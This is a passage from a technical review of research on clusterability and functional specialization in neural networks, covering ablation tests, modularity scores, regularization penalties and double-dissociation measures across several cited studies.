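Hod and colleagues did find one kind of coherence fairly reliably. Images generated to excite a whole group of neurons at once usually excited clusters more strongly than random groups. Some of this is expected for clusters based on weights, because neurons in the same cluster tend to have strong connections to the same earlier neurons. An image that excites one will therefore often excite the others.

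Their control would improve the experiments of Golechha and colleagues. Comparing each cluster with 19 random groups would show the spread of results better than using the four groups from one arbitrary division of an ordinary network. Drawing the random groups from the network trained for clusterability would also keep everything else about the network the same.

Comparisons between true clusters and random groups of neurons need to be made one layer at a time. In the trained 64-by-64 layer, a true cluster keeps all 256 of its internal weights in an ON-intervention. With 16 random neurons on each side, only about 64 of the 256 weights between them lie inside a cluster, and the rest are close to zero. True clusters would then do better simply because their connections were intact.

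### What the tests leave open

The experiments show that trained networks can reach a very high $C$ without any added specialization, but not how they reach it. ReLU rescaling leaves every ON and OFF result unchanged, so these tests can't detect it. The small models have no biases or LayerNorm, which rules out hidden influence through those. It seems unlikely that one cluster does all the computation, since different clusters mattered for different CIFAR-10 classes and GPT-2's four clusters were about equally useful. It is more plausible that GPT-2's clusters duplicate each other's computation, if the appendix's interpretation is right.

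It is also possible that no trick was involved. The ON and OFF tests measure only selective loss, not influence between clusters, so the trained clusters may influence each other less than before while dividing up the work no better. The formula for four small classifiers describes such a network. The influence test, which swaps in signals from a different input, could check whether the clusters do influence each other less.

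Zeroing also puts the network in a state that rarely occurs in normal use. A single ReLU neuron often outputs zero, but 48 of a layer's 64 neurons rarely do so at once. In GPT-2, LayerNorm then rescales whatever remains. A failure after zeroing may therefore come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of an ability. Comparing the network with an ordinary one only partly solves this problem, because the same intervention disturbs the two networks differently.

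Golechha and colleagues suggest that the tests may have missed specialization in their clusters by using tasks of the wrong granularity. If one cluster handled outlines and another colours, every class would need both, and a test by class would miss the division. This is reasonable, and could explain why neither Gemma model showed any specialization on the chemistry data. But the arbitrary clusters in ordinary networks might equally handle sub-tasks that the tests missed, so this explanation gives no reason to think that training for $C$ helped.

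The defence can be tested without choosing the sub-tasks beforehand. For each input, one could freeze each of the four clusters at its average in turn and record how much the loss rises. If clusters do different jobs, some inputs should depend mainly on one cluster and some on another, whatever their labels. The defence would have some support if this pattern were stronger in networks trained for clusterability than in ordinary ones.

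Methods for finding sub-tasks automatically are beginning to appear. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, presented at ICLR 2026, breaks a network's weights into small components and then groups those that tend to be important on the same inputs, even when they are in different layers. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. A method like this could show whether the groups it finds in a network trained for $C$ match the blocks that training imposed.

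Weight clusters might well not match functions. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) examined neurons that specialize in rare words in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. These neurons were spread out instead of forming modular clusters, and attention didn't preferentially route rare words to them. Specialized neurons can evidently develop in ordinary training without a cluster of their own.

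## Networks whose sub-tasks are known in advance

Researchers are less likely to test for specialization in the wrong sub-tasks when they build the task out of known parts. If a network has to recognize two separate digits or compute four unrelated functions, they can compare its clusters with an obvious division of labour. The network can still solve the task some other way, so a mismatch shows only that it didn't use the division they had in mind.

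### Two digits and one shared bit

Béna and Goodman built recurrent networks, which process their inputs over several time steps, from two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Ideally, each module recognizes its own digit and sends the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

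Every connection inside a module exists, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules. The modularity score is then

$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

with a maximum of 0.5. This version of $Q$ counts connections and ignores their strength, so rescaling the weights can't improve it.

They measured specialization in three ways. In module probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to read a digit from one module's activity. In module ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules together and then blanked out one of them. In the correlation test, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained. Each test gives a module one score per digit, which they adjust so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the two modules' scores for the first digit minus their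 scores for the second, the network's specialization is

$$F=\frac{|F_0-F_1|}{2}.$$

For example, if each module scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.7 on the other one, $F$ is 0.2.

Even with $Q$ above 0.4, the networks showed only weak specialization. All three measures rose sharply only as $Q$ approached 0.5.

The formula helps to explain this. At a $Q$ of 0.4, 11 percent of the connections between modules remain, or 69 in each direction, although the task needs only one bit. With a single connection in each direction, $Q$ is 0.498. A given $Q$ allows far more communication in a larger network. Two modules of 1,000 neurons with a $Q$ of 0.49 would have about 10,000 connections each way. Béna and Goodman found that when each module has its own input, the number of connections between modules is the main influence on specialization.

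An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used 100 neurons per module and partly different tests. They reported little or no specialization at a $Q$ of 0.35, which is already above Newman's usual threshold for a good division. Two of their three measures began to rise only above a $Q$ of 0.49. The third, based on which weights were most useful for recognizing each digit, began to rise earlier, but did not rise substantially until about 0.4.

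In the 2025 experiments, small modules and few connections between them also encouraged specialization. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and specialization appeared when a single module was too small to recognize both. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were nearly always the same, since recognizing one then reveals the other. If these results carry over to larger networks, training a wide network for clusterability is unlikely to produce specialized clusters, because each cluster is large enough to do the whole task.

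In some networks, each module had its own output, and the network used the output of the more confident module as its answer. Often, one module then made all the decisions. That module has to know both digits, so measured specialization is low, although Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are different jobs. Specialization also changed over time, dropping as soon as the modules communicated over many connections. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it.

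All three tests measure what information a module's activity contains, but the network may never use some of that information, so some of the apparent mixing may not affect its answers. Ablating a module and measuring how the network's own answers change would test this better than training a new classifier on the module's activity.

### Two images in one picture

Filan and colleagues hypothesized that separate computations make a network clusterable. To test this, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class, and the network has to name that class. In the "diff" version, the digits are independent, and the network has to give the last digit of their sum. They expected "diff" to produce more clusterable networks, because one group of neurons could process the left image and another the right. They did the same with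 Fashion-MNIST, using the clothing items' class numbers in place of digits.

| Images | Pruned | "Same": n-cut | "Same": shuffled copies | "Diff": n-cut | "Diff": shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.04 | 10.10 | 9.87 | 10.31 |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.92 | 9.04 | 8.46 | 9.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.78 | 9.92 | 9.88 | 10.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.45 | 8.80 | 8.64 | 9.05 |

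In every row, the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies is larger for "diff". All ten "diff" networks beat every copy both before and after pruning, while the ten "same" networks did so in 13 of 20 comparisons. The raw n-cut, however, is lower for "diff" on MNIST but higher on Fashion-MNIST.

This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. "Diff" is also harder, with a test accuracy of about 72 percent on Fashion-MNIST compared with 94 percent for "same", so the two versions differ in more than the independence of their parts. The "diff" gaps for Fashion-MNIST are about the same size as the gap for networks that memorized random labels. The experiment's main advantage is that Filan and colleagues know which pixels belong to which image, but they report only scores, not whether any cluster responds specifically to the left or right image. They could check this by replacing the right-hand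 image and recording which clusters' activity changes.

The convolutional networks took the two images in separate input channels instead. The n-cut was lower for "diff" in all four comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.38. But "diff" networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies in only 4 of 20 comparisons, all before pruning.

In another experiment, Filan and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of MNIST digits and images from a set called LINES, in which the network counts white vertical lines. In one mixture, both kinds of image could have any label from 0 to 9. In the other, LINES images had labels 0 to 4 and digits had labels 5 to 9. They reasoned that if different regions of the network specialized in different kinds of image, training on the mixtures should give a lower n-cut than training on either source alone. The n-cuts for the mixtures instead fell between those for the two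 sources.

| Training images | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| LINES only | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixture, shared labels | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixture, separate labels | 8.26 | 7.78 |

They warn that LINES is artificial and that networks trained on it with dropout overfitted badly, with a test accuracy of only 30 percent.

The prediction may also have been too strong. If a network with perfectly even connections split into two unconnected halves, one for each kind of image, with six of the twelve clusters in each, its n-cut would fall only from 11 to $5+5=10$. That improvement is smaller than the 1.5 difference between the scores for MNIST and LINES alone. Real networks couldn't separate completely anyway, because digits and lines use the same pixels, and about half of these networks' weights connect pixels to the first hidden layer. In the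 side-by-side images, by contrast, each part of the task has its own pixels.

So the mixtures don't show that the networks failed to specialize. Counting how often each neuron fires on lines and on digits would be more informative than the n-cut.

### Penalizing weights and activity together

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes a task with an even clearer structure. A network receives four independent numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and must output $f_1(x_1)$ to $f_4(x_4)$, where each $f_i$ is a random curve. The obvious solution is four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in early layers and undo the mixing later. Ordinary training finds solutions that mix the inputs.

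The researchers first tried to discourage mixing by adding random noise to each neuron's activity during training. The network stayed mixed when the noise had the same size everywhere, but formed four modules when the noise grew with the neuron's activity. A mixed network relies on unwanted contributions from the other inputs cancelling exactly, and noise disturbs this cancellation.

They then derived a penalty with a similar effect. If hidden neuron $j$ has activity $h_j$ and noise with a variance proportional to $|h_j|^\alpha$, its outgoing weights $v_{ij}$ pass that noise on to the outputs. For one hidden layer, the expected squared error this adds is proportional to

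$$R_\alpha=\sum_j |h_j|^\alpha\sum_i v_{ij}^2.$$

With $\alpha=0$, this is an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. With $\alpha=2$, it multiplies squared weights by squared activity, and this version avoids two of the problems with clusterability regularizers.

One is ReLU rescaling. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of $c$ turns its contribution into

$$|c\,h_j|^\alpha\sum_i\left(\frac{v_{ij}}{c}\right)^2=c^{\alpha-2}\,|h_j|^\alpha\sum_i v_{ij}^2.$$

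The factor is 1 when $\alpha=2$, so rescaling doesn't change the penalty. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty falls as $c$ grows, so training could lower it by rescaling alone.

The other is padding with dead neurons. A dead neuron's outgoing weights add nothing to $R_2$ and get no gradient from it, so training does not push them to grow.

The protection against rescaling is weaker in deeper networks. There, the penalty adds up one such term per layer, so the incoming weights of later hidden neurons also count, as outgoing weights of the layer before. Scaling down every neuron in the later hidden layers shrinks those terms by a factor of $c^2$ without changing the function, and only the term for the last hidden layer is unaffected. Real noise with $\alpha=2$ doesn't have this weakness, because it grows and shrinks with the activity in every layer. The deeper networks did become modular in the experiments,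 so the weakness evidently didn't prevent the penalty from working.

Several alternatives did worse. An L2 penalty on the weights produced no modules, and penalizing activity alone produced modules but also dead neurons. Dropout produced modules too, and the researchers show that it acts like noise with $\alpha=2$. This may be why Filan and colleagues' networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies when trained with dropout.

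Changing the task gives the best evidence that these modules reflect it. When the researchers mixed two of the four inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When they mixed two of the outputs instead, the first three layers had four modules, and only the last layer did the mixing. The connections followed the task's structure layer by layer, which a single score for the whole network could not have shown.

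### Why linear networks and small datasets fail

Modules didn't form in a linear network, which has no ReLU, when it learned simply to copy its four inputs. A smaller example shows why. Suppose two independent inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two linear hidden neurons copy them to the outputs. If each neuron copies one input with weights of 1, the average penalty $R_2$ is 2. The hidden neurons could also mix the inputs:

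$$h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The outputs $y_1=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y_2=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$ still equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each hidden neuron has a variance of 1 and outgoing weights whose squares sum to 1, so the penalty is again 2 and the training objective does not favor the separate version.

Random curves break this tie in favor of neurons that receive a single input. A ReLU neuron that receives only $x_1$ switches on at a fixed value of $x_1$, so it can produce a bend in $f_1$ there. A neuron that receives a mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ switches on at a value of $x_1$ that depends on $x_2$, so other neurons have to correct the error.

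As an exception, linear networks do form separate modules if only one input is nonzero at a time and $\alpha=1$. In the small example, setting each input to 1 in turn gives a total penalty of 2 for the separate version and about 2.83 for the mixed one.

Even with a suitable penalty and a nonlinear network, modules form only with enough training data, and the amount required grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that $f_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$, the network needs examples close enough together to show how the output changes in each direction, and a fixed number of examples quickly becomes sparser as inputs are added. The researchers estimate that the requirement grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $D$ is the number of functions and $m$ is the number of examples needed for one. If $m$ were 10, two functions would need about 200 examples and four would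 need about 40,000. A designer who knew the structure could build four separate networks and train them with far less data.

Even a known structure doesn't guarantee that modules learn the intended functions. In a related experiment, researchers gave each of a network's two modules only one input and withheld half of the input region during training. The modules usually learned functions that also worked in the withheld half. In about 2 or 3 of 20 runs, however, they learned different functions that matched the training data equally well but failed in the withheld half.

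### Specialists without weight clusters

A sparsity penalty can also produce specialization. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two binary numbers. They switched off each weight in turn to see which outputs changed. For each of the five tasks, they kept only the most important weights. Each resulting subnetwork still worked well on its own task but less well on the others.

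An L1 penalty made these subnetworks smaller and more selective, mainly in the deeper layers. Shi and colleagues measured selectivity with a score that is higher when each important weight matters for fewer rules. In the deepest of three hidden layers, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty produced larger, less selective subnetworks. The researchers could also connect the subnetworks for new tasks without retraining. For example, they computed $a(a+b)$ by passing the output of the addition subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork. With a strong L1 penalty, the connected subnetworks were at least as accurate as the full network.

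The n-cut of these networks is unknown because their clusterability wasn't measured. But Filan and colleagues found that networks trained with an L1 penalty were among their least clusterable relative to shuffled copies. They used different networks and tasks, so the two results don't directly conflict. Together, the results suggest that a poor n-cut after L1 training is weak evidence against specialization.

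Networks can also be trained to use groups of neurons selectively. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer into modules and keep only the most active one for each image. An extra loss term, which does not use the image labels, encourages a clear choice for each image and balanced use of the modules overall. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Networks trained for weight clusters showed much less of this specialization.

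Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same extra loss but kept every module switched on. The modules still specialized, but they came to depend on each other and didn't work well alone, so it would not have been safe to study or remove them separately.

### Separate functions in a network that looks mixed

The mixed linear network that copies two inputs separates its functions perfectly, because changing $x_1$ affects only $y_1$. But every weight has the same absolute value, $1/\sqrt2$, and the weight graph leaves out signs, so the graph is the same as that of the all-ones network except for scale. Both networks therefore have a best two-way n-cut of 1, and for the natural division $C$ is 1/2 and $Q$ is 0. These chance-level scores are the same even though the mixed network's outputs are completely independent and the all-ones network's outputs are identical.

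ReLU networks can have this problem too. Since $\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)=u$, four ReLU neurons can replace the two linear ones, and the best n-cut is still 1.

In the linear version, the functions are separate but lie along directions that combine neurons. Removing the combination $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ from the hidden activity eliminates $y_1$ and leaves $y_2$ intact. Switching off $h_1$ damages both outputs, so an ablation test on single neurons also makes the functions look mixed.

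Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in trained networks. Their test is double dissociation, a standard from brain research. Damage to one part should impair task A but spare task B, and damage to another part should do the reverse. They score it as

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B),\;0\big),$$

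where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy on the intended tasks, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the unintended drops on the other task. If the intended drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the unintended ones are 0.2 and 0.1, the index is $0.5-0.2=0.3$. Because it uses the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended one, a single clean ablation isn't enough for a high score.

One study trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks and tried to separate two that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh.

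| How the two parts were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, by how much they vary on each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks have specialized neurons, so all three methods work. In the tanh networks, ablating groups of neurons showed no separation, and searching for a better choice of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation revealed a clear separation. A general linear map, which can also stretch the activity and use non-perpendicular directions, revealed an even clearer one.

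To check whether a flexible enough map could separate anything, Saha and colleagues used the same method on tasks that share much of their computation. Even with the best settings, the index was never above about 0.05. In separate networks that had to judge either motion or colour, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore seems to come from the networks rather than from the search, although 0.47 is the best result from a range of settings.

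The motion and colour networks also show that information can be decoded from a particular direction in a network without the network depending on it there. A single direction explained about 77 percent of the variance in the strength of the motion or colour signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same uncertainty affects the probing tests on Béna and Goodman's modules.

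Saha and colleagues report similar patterns in image and language models when separating content from style and grammar from meaning. This evidence is weaker because they checked only whether, for example, inputs with the same content lie close together in the content directions, and didn't test the separation by ablation.

Separate functions can also appear before the weights become modular. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to keep the activity of two groups of neurons statistically independent. The tasks included remembering two separate bits and separating two mixed signals. The groups took on different roles before the connections became modular, and the connections ended up only moderately so.

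A network with a poor neuron-level score may still have separate functions, but a developer can't remove one just by deleting a group of neurons. To remove a function from Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, a developer has to find the right directions in the network's activity and subtract them at every time step.
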